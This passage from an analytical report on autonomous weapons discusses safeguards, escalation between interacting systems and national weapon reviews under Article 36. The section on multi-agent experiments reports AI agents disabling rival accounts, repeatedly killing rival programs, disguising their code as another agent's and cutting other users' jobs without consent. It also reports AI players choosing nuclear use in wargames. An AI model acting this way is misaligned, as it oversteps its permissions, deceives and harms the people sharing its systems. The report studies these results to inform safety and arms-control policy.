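Designers can also limit the harm in advance. A timer that deactivates the weapon, a rule for what it does when it loses its communication link, and limits on its ammunition or area all work even if nobody notices the fault. The table applies these measures to the example of 50 drones that together make five attacks a second.

| Safeguard | Wrong attacks in the illustration | Main weakness |
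|---|---|---|
| Override after 40 seconds | 200 | Needs an alert operator and a working link |
| Two munitions per drone | At most 100 | Does not prevent the first attacks |
| Timer with 15 seconds left when the fault begins | At most 75 | Gives little protection early in a long mission |
| Halt after 10 seconds without a signal | At most 50 after the link fails | Does nothing while the link works |
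| Limit on area | No fixed number, but none outside the area | Depends on the drone knowing where it is |

Limits on ammunition and time are the simplest to rely on, because they do not require the weapon to detect that anything is wrong. But they reduce its military value. A drone with two munitions has to return sooner, and a short timer may expire before the target appears. An area limit depends on navigation, so an enemy who sends false satellite signals might lead a drone outside its area without the drone detecting it.

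A cap on ammunition would not have saved the Tornado, because the battery destroyed it in a single engagement. A rule against firing into a safe return corridor could have helped, provided the aircraft stayed in the corridor and the battery had the corridor's location.

The rule for a lost link is the hardest to choose. Scharre's three options cover what a craft may attack after losing contact, but designers must also decide whether it flies home, circles until the link returns or destroys itself. Self-destruction may drop debris on people below, while neutralising the weapon avoids an explosion in the air but may leave explosives on the ground. For a weapon that hunts for targets near civilians, stopping new attacks seems the best default, since the usual result is only a failed mission.

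Defensive weapons are different because waiting for confirmation can endanger their crews. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had a poor link to its headquarters, but the rules allowed it to fire in self-defence. If the rules had required outside confirmation, the two airmen would probably have lived. But if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, it might have killed the Patriot crew while they waited for an answer.

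### The stop command as a target for the enemy

Any signal that can stop a weapon is valuable to the enemy, because an enemy that can forge it can switch off a whole fleet at once instead of shooting the drones down one at a time.

The usual protection is cryptographic. The operator's equipment attaches to each command a code that only someone with a secret key can produce, and the weapon ignores commands without a valid code. Each command also needs a fresh number or time stamp, so that an enemy cannot record a genuine stop command and replay it later. But each of these checks can go wrong in an emergency. A weapon with an outdated key will reject a genuine order to stop, much as the Patriot battery could not use the unencrypted IFF query because it lacked the codes. Giving the key to more people makes it more likely that somebody can act in time, but also that the enemy will obtain it.

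An enemy can jam even an encrypted link, because drowning out a signal does not require understanding it. Designers therefore have to choose what the weapon does when it loses contact. If it continues until it receives a stop command, jamming removes the override. If it continues only while it receives regular permission, the enemy can easily defend against it by jamming the link. Directional antennas and backup channels make jamming harder but not impossible, so designers still have to make this choice.

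An enemy can also exploit the operator's caution without interfering with the link. If crews learn to hold fire whenever a track might be a friendly aircraft, an attacker has a reason to make its missiles look like friendly aircraft.

The dilemma is mildest for a gun or launcher with its crew beside it, since a cable can carry the stop command and there is no radio signal to jam or forge. It is most severe for long-range drones in contested airspace. A state that lets these drones continue after they lose contact should assume that nobody will be able to stop them, and limit their operating time, area and ammunition accordingly.

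## Whether the behaviour of interacting systems can be known before use

If people often cannot stop a weapon in time, its owner has more reason to find out beforehand how it will behave. Testing can reveal much of this for a single weapon. Engineers can present a patrol boat with fixed targets, decoys and scripted intruders, and record what it does. But another autonomous system, unlike a scripted intruder, responds to what the boat does. The outcome then depends on both systems, so testing either one alone is not enough to predict it.

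### A model of two systems that answer each other

Imagine that two states' weapons exchange fire, each in proportion to what it receives. A answers with *a* times the force it has just received, and B answers with *b* times. If A opens with force F, B answers with bF, and A then answers with abF. Each full round multiplies A's fire by ab, so:

**A's fire after n rounds = F × (ab)ⁿ**

The exchange dies out if ab is below 1, but if ab is above 1 it grows until something outside the model stops it, such as a lack of ammunition.

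Suppose A's designers chose a factor of 0.8, so that A's boats always return a little less fire than they receive. After ten rounds, A's fire falls to 28 percent of its opening level if B's factor is 1.1 (ab = 0.88), but rises to about six times that level if B's factor is 1.5 (ab = 1.2). A's boats are identical in both cases, so A could not learn which outcome to expect by testing them alone.

Testing A's boats against each other could even be misleading. Two of them together give 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so every exercise would end quickly, and the testers might conclude that the boats calm any exchange.

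If both states kept their factors below 1, every exchange would die out. But each state knows only its own factor and has reasons to keep it secret. A state that thinks a weak reply invites further attacks may also choose a factor above 1.

Real weapons, unlike those in the model, fire whole shots, take damage and run out of ammunition. The factor can also change during the exchange, for example if B's software treats the first shot as an accident and the third as an attack. The model therefore cannot forecast a battle, but it shows how an encounter like that of the patrol boats in the strait can escalate without any malfunction.

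### Two pricing programs on Amazon

A case very close to this model occurred on Amazon in 2011. A researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory wanted to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new copies were listed at $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95, according to Nanopolitan's *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011).

Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon* quotes Eisen, who checked the prices every day and worked out the pattern. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of a rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Multiplying the two factors gives about 1.268, so both prices rose by about 27 percent a day and doubled roughly every three days. Ten rounds are enough to take the higher price from $2.2 million to its peak of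 $23,698,655.93.

Both programs would have looked sensible in a test against a rival whose price never changed. If the rival charged $40, profnath's program would have settled at $39.93, slightly undercutting the rival, and bordeebook's would have settled at $50.82, a premium price.

In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), a UNIDIR paper, Vignard uses the Amazon case to warn of a "flash conflict" between military systems. Vignard notes that such events are not errors, since each algorithm correctly follows its own logic, but also calls the effects unpredictable by definition. That seems too strong, because anyone who knew both factors could have predicted the Amazon spiral with simple arithmetic. For simple systems, the obstacle is missing information, although militaries guard that information much more closely than booksellers do. For complex software, even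 someone with both programs might have to run them together to find out what happens.

Digital Trends reports that Eisen also noted the programs lacked a "built-in sanity check" on their prices. If profnath had capped its price at $200, bordeebook's price would have stopped at about $254. Profnath could have set this cap without knowing that bordeebook's program existed.

### How many tests it would take

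If ten types of autonomous system might meet, and each has 20 modes, such as patrol, pursuit and return to base, there are 45 possible pairs of types. Each pair has 20 × 20 = 400 combinations of modes, so there are 18,000 combinations to test. For encounters among three types, the total is 120 × 8,000 = 960,000. At one hour per test, the pairs would take about two years of continuous testing and the three-way encounters about 110 years. These totals leave out encounters between systems of the same type, as well as differences in weather, distance and the number of systems present.

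Testing each combination once would reveal only the failures that happen nearly every time. To show that a failure is rare, testers have to repeat the encounter. If the true failure rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials would be 0.9999ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence that the rate is lower than that, this chance must be no more than 5 percent:

**n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9999) ≈ 30,000**

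The testers therefore need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, they need about 47,000 trials in total. Running 30,000 trials for each of the 18,000 pairwise combinations would take 540 million trials. Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is not very reassuring for a large force, because it gives a 63 percent chance of at least one failure over 10,000 real encounters.

Testers can reduce this burden because some combinations will never occur, many modes behave alike, and a fast simulation might run thousands of encounters an hour. For a state's own systems, the problem is therefore mainly one of time and money. Vignard expects that testing whether one military's systems work together will be technically difficult, expensive and slow, partly because different suppliers build the systems for different purposes. If every weapon used the same code, there would be fewer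 combinations to test, but all the weapons would share any vulnerability in that code.

More trials do not solve the problem when the other system belongs to an adversary, because the 95 percent confidence applies only to the counterparts, software version and conditions that the testers used. If they had to simulate the adversary's boat, the trials tested only their guess about how it behaves. In the model above, 30,000 quiet encounters with a simulated boat whose factor is 1.1 would be no evidence about a real boat whose factor is 1.5. Captured drones and years of observation can improve the guess, but only until the adversary changes the software.

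### The market crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets offer some of the best-documented cases of fast programs interacting with programs their owners had never seen. In September 2010, staff of the two American market regulators published their findings on that year's "flash crash" (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*). They described a clear feedback loop, though others have disputed their account.

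A fund manager used a program to sell E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts for the first nine minutes, then sold aggressively for three. Their sales increased the trading volume, so the program sold faster. The traders then passed contracts back and forth among themselves because there were too few other buyers.

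FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives the timeline. The program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover. The fund manager's program kept selling as the price rose, until 2:51. The pause helped to break the loop even though nobody had found, fixed or switched off the program that was feeding it.

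CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with the rally that followed. The company has an interest in saying so, but the timeline supports it. The pause did not protect the whole market. Buyers were also disappearing from the markets for individual shares at about 2:45, and some shares briefly traded for as little as a penny. The circuit breakers that regulators approved in June do not require anyone to predict which programs will cause the next crash. They stop trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moves by 10 percent within five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010).

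The feedback loop between trading programs is good evidence that interacting weapons can be dangerous, since the programs were doing what their owners had told them to. The remedy of pausing trading is harder to copy in war because, as Scharre noted, there is no arbiter who can pause both sides. Militaries also cannot undo a missile strike the way exchanges can cancel clearly mistaken trades.

### Wargames with autonomous forces

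*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the American research organisation RAND, describes a wargame in which both sides had autonomous forces. The speed of these systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how autonomous their forces were to signal resolve. This suggests another difficulty for testers, because an adversary may switch its weapons to a more autonomous mode just as a crisis becomes dangerous.

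The game is useful mainly as an early exploration. It showed that people could escalate unintentionally under a plausible set of rules, but one game cannot show how often this would happen. A wargame is also a poor way to discover unknown machine behaviour, because people have to decide in advance how the machines perform. For another RAND project, described in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted the rules and combat statistics of a commercial tabletop game to include autonomous vehicles. Players can explore the consequences of those statistics, but they will not find an interaction effect that the rules leave out.

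Researchers can now let AI models make the decisions themselves. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The players avoided war in the first version, and again in the second, when the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third version, the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. Kenneth Payne had earlier found tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of simulations.

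League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and do not claim to have found the cause. Their players could also write their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu. But if the assigned goal matters as much as League and Dawson's runs suggest, a tester would need both a copy of the adversary's model and its instructions to predict its behaviour. Running the model many times with the wrong instructions would not help.

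### Experiments with interacting AI agents

Experiments with AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, provide larger samples. These agents did office and programming work, and most weapons in service do not run on language models, so the results cannot be used to estimate how often weapons would clash. They are better evidence on whether the behaviour of several agents can be predicted from tests of one.

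Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes the closest parallel to rival weapons. Researchers gave three copies of the same model access to one server and told each to rewrite a program there in a different programming language. The agents did not know about each other at first. Each instruction was harmless, but only one agent could succeed. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times for each model, for up to four hours each time.

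The agents quickly treated each other's changes as deliberate interference. They disabled rival accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Outcomes varied greatly by model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. The Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace, so a truce was not always a sign of restraint. Weapons that fire first and agree to a truce afterwards may already have killed people, whereas agents can restore a locked account.

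Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistake at the same time. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents sharing a job queue flooded it with requests. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Weapons that all run the same program could misread a situation all at once.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents whose users wanted different things from a shared resource. They compared teams, in which each user had a separate agent, with a single agent that served everyone, across 77 scenarios in four settings, usually with 20 runs of each arrangement. In one setting, where researchers shared a limited computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 percent of the best possible result even though they could message each other, compared with 64 percent for the single agent.

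The failures depended on the model and the setting. GPT and Qwen agents shut down or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. In a clinic setting, Opus 5 teams did better when they could not message each other directly. When agents arranged group orders and bookings, one user's special request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the message in view in only 47 to 67 percent of cases when it committed. This last result suggests that weapons could still clash even if they broadcast their intentions, because a message can arrive without affecting what the receiver does next.

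*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that even agents with the same goal can behave worse together than alone. The researchers asked either one agent or a team of nine to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but could not do both. The researchers measured safety as the share of sepsis cases that the finished software caught, and ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

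With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software scored 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's on the sepsis task. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model's team scored only 3 points lower. A developer who had tested the team only on the news task would have badly underestimated how much worse the team would do on the sepsis task.

Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap to a diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked the complete program less often and were less likely to fix the harm they found. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap, though the link was weaker on the news task. The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification together with a lead agent that had authority to change any part of the program. A military could similarly make one office responsible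 for how all its autonomous systems behave together, but two adversaries have no shared office to do this for their combined systems.

### Swarms and drones that intercept drones

A swarm is closer to these teams than to a pair of rivals, because one state owns all of it and can test it as a whole. Kayser and Pletsch (2023), in *Increasing complexity*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explain that the drones in a true swarm exchange sensor data and adapt to it. In some designs, no central planner directs the drones, and the group's behaviour results from how they react to each other. They add that most so-called swarms at public shows and military demonstrations were not true swarms, because people controlled the drones remotely or had programmed their routes. The success of such a demonstration is therefore weak evidence of how a swarm that organises itself would behave.

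One danger they identify is an error cascade, in which one drone's malfunction affects the others. The feedback model roughly shows why a small test could miss it. If each neighbour has a 10 percent chance of copying an error, a drone with four neighbours passes it to 0.4 others on average, and the error usually dies out. In a denser swarm running the same software, with 12 neighbours per drone, the average is 1.2, and the error can spread through much of the group. A military that tests ten drones and then deploys 200 may therefore be using a system whose behaviour it has not tested.

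Ukraine's use of drones to intercept Russian drones could provide more direct evidence about hostile encounters. The informative encounters would be those in which both drones changed course or fired in response to each other without a pilot's command. Counting successful interceptions would not be enough, because an attack drone on a fixed course does not react to the interceptor, so shooting it down tests only one side's responses. Investigators would need records from both sides, or at least detailed tracks of both drones.

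### Why accident theorists expect surprises

Perrow's theory of normal accidents explains why careful testing might fail even with good data. It attributes these accidents to unforeseen interactions in a complex system combined with tight coupling, which Perrow defined as having "no slack or buffer or give between two items". The Amazon sellers had a day between price changes, which gave somebody time to notice, but the trading programs in 2010 left almost no time.

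In 2016 UNIDIR applied the theory to autonomous weapons and concluded that at least some would probably be complex and tightly coupled, or belong to larger systems that were. Hidden feedback loops were a particular concern in the paper. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators disbelieved some of their instruments because the readings did not fit their idea of how the plant worked. Weapons crews could make the same mistake, and they may not think to look for an interaction between systems that each appear to be working properly. The interference that may have occurred between Patriot radars in 2003 would be an example.

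UNIDIR also warned that adding safeguards can make accidents more likely, because each extra component can interact with the rest of the system and may encourage operators to take more risks. Commanders also have other priorities and may prefer radio silence to monitoring a weapon.

Other theorists think organisations can prevent such accidents. According to high reliability theory, good design, constant training, backup systems and learning from mistakes can make even hazardous technology very safe. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres have fewer accidents than one might expect from the dangers they manage. The theory is a good reply to Perrow where one navy controls all the systems involved, and it gives that navy a strong reason to test them together and record near misses.

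This reply is much weaker for encounters between rivals. An organisation becomes reliable partly by training everyone involved and changing its procedures after something goes wrong. Two hostile navies do not train together, and each may hide its near misses from the other. Perrow's theory therefore seems more convincing for hostile interactions than for a single well-run weapon. But the theory does not predict how often accidents will happen. It is consistent with one accident every three years or one every 300 years, so it cannot settle whether a particular weapon is too dangerous to use.

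### Limits that hold whatever the other system does

The best reply to this is that a state only needs to guarantee that its own system stays within acceptable limits whatever the other system does, which does not require predicting every encounter. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues point out in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* that an AI system's hardware and software restrict what it can do, so its unpredictability always has limits. They add that a highly unpredictable system might be acceptable under certain conditions if it could do only negligible harm. An unarmed boat, for example, cannot open fire even if it manoeuvres strangely when it meets a rival.

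Limits also make testing much easier. Testers could check a limit on firing in each mode without knowing what the system will meet. For the ten types of system in the earlier example, that means checking 200 modes rather than 18,000 pairwise combinations. The check is easier still if a simple device, separate from the targeting software, counts the shots and blocks the trigger, because engineers may be able to test every state of a counter but could never do so for the whole weapon.

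Some experimental evidence supports enforcing a limit instead of relying on instructions. In the group-order setting, Paliskara and colleagues added rules telling agents not to override each other or place orders too early. Claude teams improved but still performed well below the single agent. In a separate test, the researchers reran failed cases with a technical block that prevented an agent from placing an order while it had unread messages. Opus 5 teams honoured the special request in 73 percent of these reruns, compared with 46 percent when the researchers changed nothing. The block ensured that an agent had read its messages before ordering, but not that it would act on them.

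The feedback model shows what different limits would achieve. One option is to keep A's factor low, so that the exchange dies out against a wider range of opponents:

| A's factor | The exchange dies out if B's factor is below | A's answer to 20 shots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 shots |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 16 shots |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 shots |
| 0.25 | 4 | 5 shots |
| 0 | Any value | No shots |

Only a factor of zero works against every opponent, and a system with that factor never fires back. Any other choice relies on an assumption about how strongly the adversary's system responds.

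A limit on total fire does not depend on that bet. Suppose A opens with 10 shots, its factor is 0.8 and B's is 1.5. Without a limit, A's boats would fire about 320 shots over the opening and the next ten rounds. If they can fire only 60 in total, the exchange ends once they have used them, provided that B's boats fire only in response. B's boats would then fire at most 90 shots, but if B's factor were 3, they could fire 180. A's limit therefore caps the harm A's boats do, but the harm they suffer still depends on B's factor.

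Limits on individual weapons also add up. Fifty boats limited to 60 shots each can fire 3,000 in total. If the state wants a limit of 500 for the whole fleet, the boats could keep a shared count, but an enemy could jam the communications this requires. Limiting each boat to ten shots would avoid the problem, but a boat under heavy attack could not then use an idle boat's shots.

A limit on the number of shots weakens defences most. Kayser and Pletsch report that militaries want swarms partly to overwhelm an enemy's defences with numbers. A ship that may fire only 20 interceptors cannot stop 30 incoming drones, even if every shot hits, and an enemy that learns the limit will send more than 20. A limit on range would weaken such a ship less. A gun with a range of 2 kilometres can defend its crew against nearby threats but cannot hit anything 10 kilometres away, whatever errors its software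 makes.

As with the 50 drones in the earlier example, limits on ammunition and time are the easiest to guarantee. One side cannot guarantee a minimum distance between boats if the other side's boats are faster. A's designers can promise only that their own boats will not reduce the distance.

UNIDIR was sceptical of this approach and warned that fail-safes might prove to be a "pipe dream". The warning is reasonable for safeguards that have to recognise a dangerous situation, since they can misclassify it just as the weapon can. It is less convincing for a counter that stops the weapon firing after sixty shots. But even a simple limit can have side effects. A boat that shuts down when its time limit expires may drift into a shipping lane or towards the other fleet, so designers still have to test what happens after the limit takes effect.

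Limits of this kind cannot control how people respond. Sixty shots from A's boats may be enough to kill the crew of a small ship, and that ship's government may retaliate. A state that relies on limits should therefore set them so that it expects the other government to tolerate the worst outcome they permit. This is also a prediction, and leaders often get such predictions wrong, but they have far more experience judging foreign governments than judging software they have never seen.

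## What a national weapon review can and cannot establish

A limit on shots, range or time protects people only if the designers built it in and made it tight enough for the places where the weapon will operate. The weapon review lets a state's lawyers check this before anyone uses the weapon. They can rule out dangerous uses of their own state's weapon and learn a lot about it, but much less about its encounters with an adversary's systems, because the adversary holds the evidence about those systems.

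### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The duty begins before the weapon exists, although Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, thinks a light review is enough while a state is only exploring an idea. A state that buys a weapon abroad must also review it, and cannot rely on the seller's assurances or another government's findings.

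The drafters did not define "weapon", "means" or "method" of warfare. On the usual reading, a weapon is anything that can carry out an attack. A means of warfare is other equipment that directly adds to a force's offensive capability, such as a surveillance system that supplies information for targeting. A method is the general way a force uses its weapons, and Buchan counts attacking with a swarm of drones as a method.

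The phrase "in some or all circumstances" allows reviewers to approve a weapon with conditions if only some of its uses would be unlawful. This is probably the right outcome for most autonomous weapons. If nobody could ever use a weapon lawfully, the state must reject it.

Reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected use. Boulanin's *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* (2015) quotes the ICRC's commentary on the treaty, under which states need not analyse every possible misuse because people can misuse almost any weapon. A reviewer should not reject a rifle because a soldier might shoot a prisoner with it, but this reasoning is harder to apply to a weapon whose behaviour depends on what it encounters.

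States have no duty to publish a review or even to disclose that they carried one out, and no international body checks the reviews. Most states keep them secret for security reasons, which Buchan says has led to doubts about how rigorous the reviews are. Sweden is a partial exception, since anyone can request its review body's unclassified decisions.

### Which states review their weapons

The treaty binds more than 170 states. Some lawyers argue that with so many parties the duty has become customary law, which would bind other states too. Buchan objects that most parties do not seem to comply, and that Israel and the United States are the only states outside the treaty publicly known to conduct reviews. The United States conducts them as a matter of policy and has said that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel praises reviews as the best way to ensure that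 a state uses only lawful weapons, but it has not accepted a customary duty either.

The ICRC also derives a duty to review from the Geneva Conventions, under which states must "respect and ensure respect" for IHL. Buchan agrees that this requires a review before a state fields a weapon, but considers the duty narrower than the one in Article 36 because it covers only IHL and does not apply while the state is still studying or developing the weapon.

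The latest count of states known to conduct reviews is "fewer than 20", which Buchan takes from a 2019 article. Boulanin put the number at 12 to 15 in 2015, and the campaign group Article 36 put it at fewer than 30 a year later. These figures are too rough to show a trend, but by any of them, most parties to the treaty have no publicly known procedure. Boulanin suggests that some governments do not know about the duty to conduct reviews, some lack money or experts, and others trust the countries that sell them weapons.

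SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, has described the weapon review procedures of nine states: the United States, New Zealand, Britain, Germany, Sweden, Norway, Belgium, Switzerland and the Netherlands. China and Russia are not among them, but they may still conduct reviews.

The procedures also differ in strength. As Boulanin described them in 2015, Germany's review group sat inside the defence ministry and made non-binding recommendations. Sweden's was an independent body that conducted two or three reviews a year, but its decisions were not binding either.

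### A worked example: a ship-defence swarm

Suppose a navy wants to buy a swarm of 40 small interceptor drones for its frigates. When the ship comes under attack, an officer activates the swarm. The drones share sensor data and divide the targets among themselves, and each drone explodes beside its target. Their target profile is any small object flying towards the ship at more than 100 kilometres an hour. The officer watches the engagement and can recall the drones.

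The reviewer would begin by asking for the manufacturer's technical documents, the navy's plan for using the swarm, and independent test reports. Boulanin recommends testing hardware and software separately and then the whole system, which here means all 40 drones, because they may divide targets differently from a group of four. The reviewer would also ask how often the recall command works, how often critical functions fail, and what a drone does when it loses its link.

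Damian Copeland, a colonel in the Australian Defence Force, sets out the usual legal steps of a weapon review in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024). The reviewer first decides whether the system needs a review, then looks for a treaty that specifically bans or restricts it. None exists for a swarm like this one. The reviewer next applies the general prohibitions on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or are indiscriminate by nature, and may then add limits from national policy.

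A traditional review normally stops there because the commander is responsible for choosing lawful targets. The swarm selects its own targets, so Copeland would add a "functional review" of whether its software can do this lawfully. The reviewer identifies the targeting rules that apply, sets a performance standard, and examines test data for each setting where the navy expects to use the swarm. The reviewer then decides how much human control the swarm needs.

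Suppose testers fly remotely piloted stand-ins for light aircraft past the swarm 400 times over open sea and 400 times near a busy coast. The swarm attacks none of them at sea but attacks 12 near the coast, or 3 percent, because aircraft descending towards an airfield behind the ship match the target profile. With no errors in 400 trials at sea, the testers can be 95 percent confident only that the error rate there is below about 0.75 percent. The reviewer might accept that limit where civilian aircraft rarely fly low towards a warship, but an error rate of 3 percent near an airfield would be very hard to justify.

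The swarm would then be lawful in some circumstances, and the reviewer could approve it on conditions such as these:

| Condition | Purpose | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Activate only over open sea, at least 20 km from the coast | Avoids the setting with the known errors | Separate test results for each setting |
| No drone flies more than 5 km from the ship or for more than ten minutes | Limits the area and time the officer must assess | Tests of both limits, including with false satellite signals |
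| The officer can recall every drone, and a drone that loses its link for five seconds disarms and lands in the sea | Provides override and, if it fails, self-deactivation | Recall tests, including under jamming |
| The crew checks for civilian aircraft and ships within 5 km before activation | Supports the commander's duty to take precautions | Trials with a crew and realistic traffic |
| No change to target selection without a new review | Keeps the approval tied to the tested software | A record of each software version |

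Buchan gives a similar example of an armed vehicle that distinguishes civilians from combatants well at low speed in good weather but not on rough ground in bad weather. Buchan suggests giving commanders a checklist. If no workable conditions would make a weapon lawful, the reviewer should reject it.

The conditions under which reviewers approve a weapon are useless if the crew never hears of them. Buchan cites a 2023 expert meeting at which participants stressed that users and their legal advisers need to know these conditions. In a country whose review body only advises, someone else must also turn the conditions into orders.

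### What changes when the swarm meets other systems

Suppose an allied frigate 8 kilometres away launches its own swarm. Some of its interceptors chase a target towards the first ship, and the first swarm attacks them because they match its target profile. The allied swarm may then classify the attackers as new threats and respond. Both swarms could have passed their national reviews, because neither review would have tested the two together.

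The two navies can discover this interaction effect in a joint trial, and might fix it with a shared identification signal or separate operating areas. But the reviewer may have no legal reason to insist on the trial, because the IHL rules on attacks mainly protect civilians, and the loss of an ally's uncrewed drones doesn't harm any. The reviewer might reasonably treat the effect as a military rather than legal problem unless crewed aircraft or civilians are nearby.

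An enemy swarm is harder to assess because the reviewer cannot request its software or test reports. Its drones might retreat when the interceptors approach, drawing the interceptors towards a ferry. The reviewer cannot know whether this will happen, but can establish that no interceptor will fly beyond 5 kilometres, whatever the swarm does. If that limit holds and the crew has checked the area within it, the danger to the ferry is much smaller.

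This reasoning does not rule out an accidental war. When the rival patrol boats clash in the strait, every shot may hit a warship with no civilians nearby, so each state's reviewer could conclude that its boats comply with the rules on distinction and proportionality. Article 36 also covers any other rule of international law that binds the state, which could include the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. But the steps that Boulanin and Copeland describe cover how a weapon harms people and objects during a conflict, not whether it might start one.

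### Whether an encounter is part of expected use

A state could argue that its reviewer need not consider the enemy's autonomous systems, because their behaviour is not part of the "use" of its own weapon and could vary in countless ways. This argument is weak for a swarm that the navy is buying to fight enemy drones. The ICRC commentary excuses states from foreseeing misuse of a weapon, but an enemy drone's evasion of an interceptor is not misuse of the interceptor.

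The ICRC also expects the user of an autonomous weapon to understand how it reacts to deception, countermeasures and other defensive action. It would be odd if the reviewer could ignore reactions that the user must understand. The better reading is that expected use includes encounters with the kinds of systems an enemy is likely to have, but not with every program those systems might run.

The reviewer must still decide where to stop. Digital Watch's *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies* (2018) reports a talk by Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency, who said that autonomy works only within a technology's "design space", the conditions its designers had in mind, and soon becomes unpredictable outside it. He thought it unrealistic to control for every setting, but wanted extensive tests and competent operators.

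A reviewer could list the kinds of enemy systems used in testing and approve the swarm for use only against those. That might work for an offensive weapon, since the commander can usually choose not to launch it. A captain whose ship is under attack by an unfamiliar drone will probably activate the swarm anyway, so for a defensive weapon, limits on area and time are more useful than a list of enemy systems.

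### What a reviewer can learn from simulation

Boulanin suggests using computer simulation to test many scenarios at lower cost. Simulation can reveal problems. For example, if a simulated enemy swarm lures the interceptors into a shipping lane, the reviewer has found a danger that a real enemy could create.

A clean result in simulation is weaker evidence than a failure, because the simulated enemy is only a guess. Stop Killer Robots went further in *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the CCW experts, which said that realistic simulations can only indicate how simpler, deterministic systems will behave, and that more complex systems "could not reliably be tested in this way". This seems too sweeping, because a failure in simulation is informative even for a complex system.

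The swarm's own software may be opaque too. Buchan points out that a weapon may distinguish civilians from combatants very well in tests without anyone being able to explain why, so its success may be "more luck than judgement". The reviewer then has little reason to assume it will do as well against something new.

Simulation is therefore most useful for finding conditions to attach to a weapon's approval. A reviewer deciding whether the swarm is safe against an enemy's secret program should rely on limits that the enemy cannot change, for the reasons given in the previous section.

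### Whether to review the weapon, the swarm or the network

Reviewing one interceptor drone is not enough, because it might pass every test while the swarm behaves badly. The swarm may also depend on the ship's radar, a satellite link and data from other ships. According to Buchan, the Netherlands and Switzerland ask whether a component is an "integral element" of the weapon, and would include a targeting sensor in the review of a missile system. Buchan applies this test to Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, and considers it a single weapon system because an unbroken chain connects the detection of a projectile to its interception.

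Under this test, the review should cover the ship's radar, and an allied ship's radar too if the swarm relies on it to select targets. Boulanin notes that reviewers may have to consider many scenarios in which different parts of such a network fail. Each additional part makes the review slower and more expensive.

An ally's swarm is not a component of the swarm under review, and an enemy's certainly is not. A reviewer could still consider the two allied swarms together by treating their joint operation as a method of warfare. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so its reviewers would have to consider joint operation as part of reviewing a particular weapon. Even a state that reviews methods can examine only its own side of an encounter with an enemy.

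### Software updates and learning after deployment

States and lawyers generally agree that a modified weapon can count as new. Buchan would require a new review after a material change, but not continuous review. Making a drone lighter to save fuel does not require a new review, but changing cyber-defence software so that it pursues attackers into their own networks does.

Updates that counter enemy deception are harder to classify. Two US Army lawyers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, give an example in the Lieber Institute's *Future of Warfare and Law Series*. An enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and autonomous weapons stop recognising the tanks. Engineers could retrain the software within hours, but Army rules require a new review if a change substantially alters a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects. One headquarters office handles these reviews, an arrangement McKee and Colclough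 call a "single point of failure" that cannot keep up with innovation like that in Ukraine.

They suggest letting lawyers in combat units carry out preliminary reviews, or regional commands review changes to a system that headquarters has already approved. A fast-track board could also use AI to identify urgent cases. Reviews do need to be fast, but Buchan doubts that commanders and their advisers in the field will always have enough technical knowledge. For example, a unit's lawyer might not think to ask whether the retrained weapon now mistakes a truck carrying tyres for a tank.

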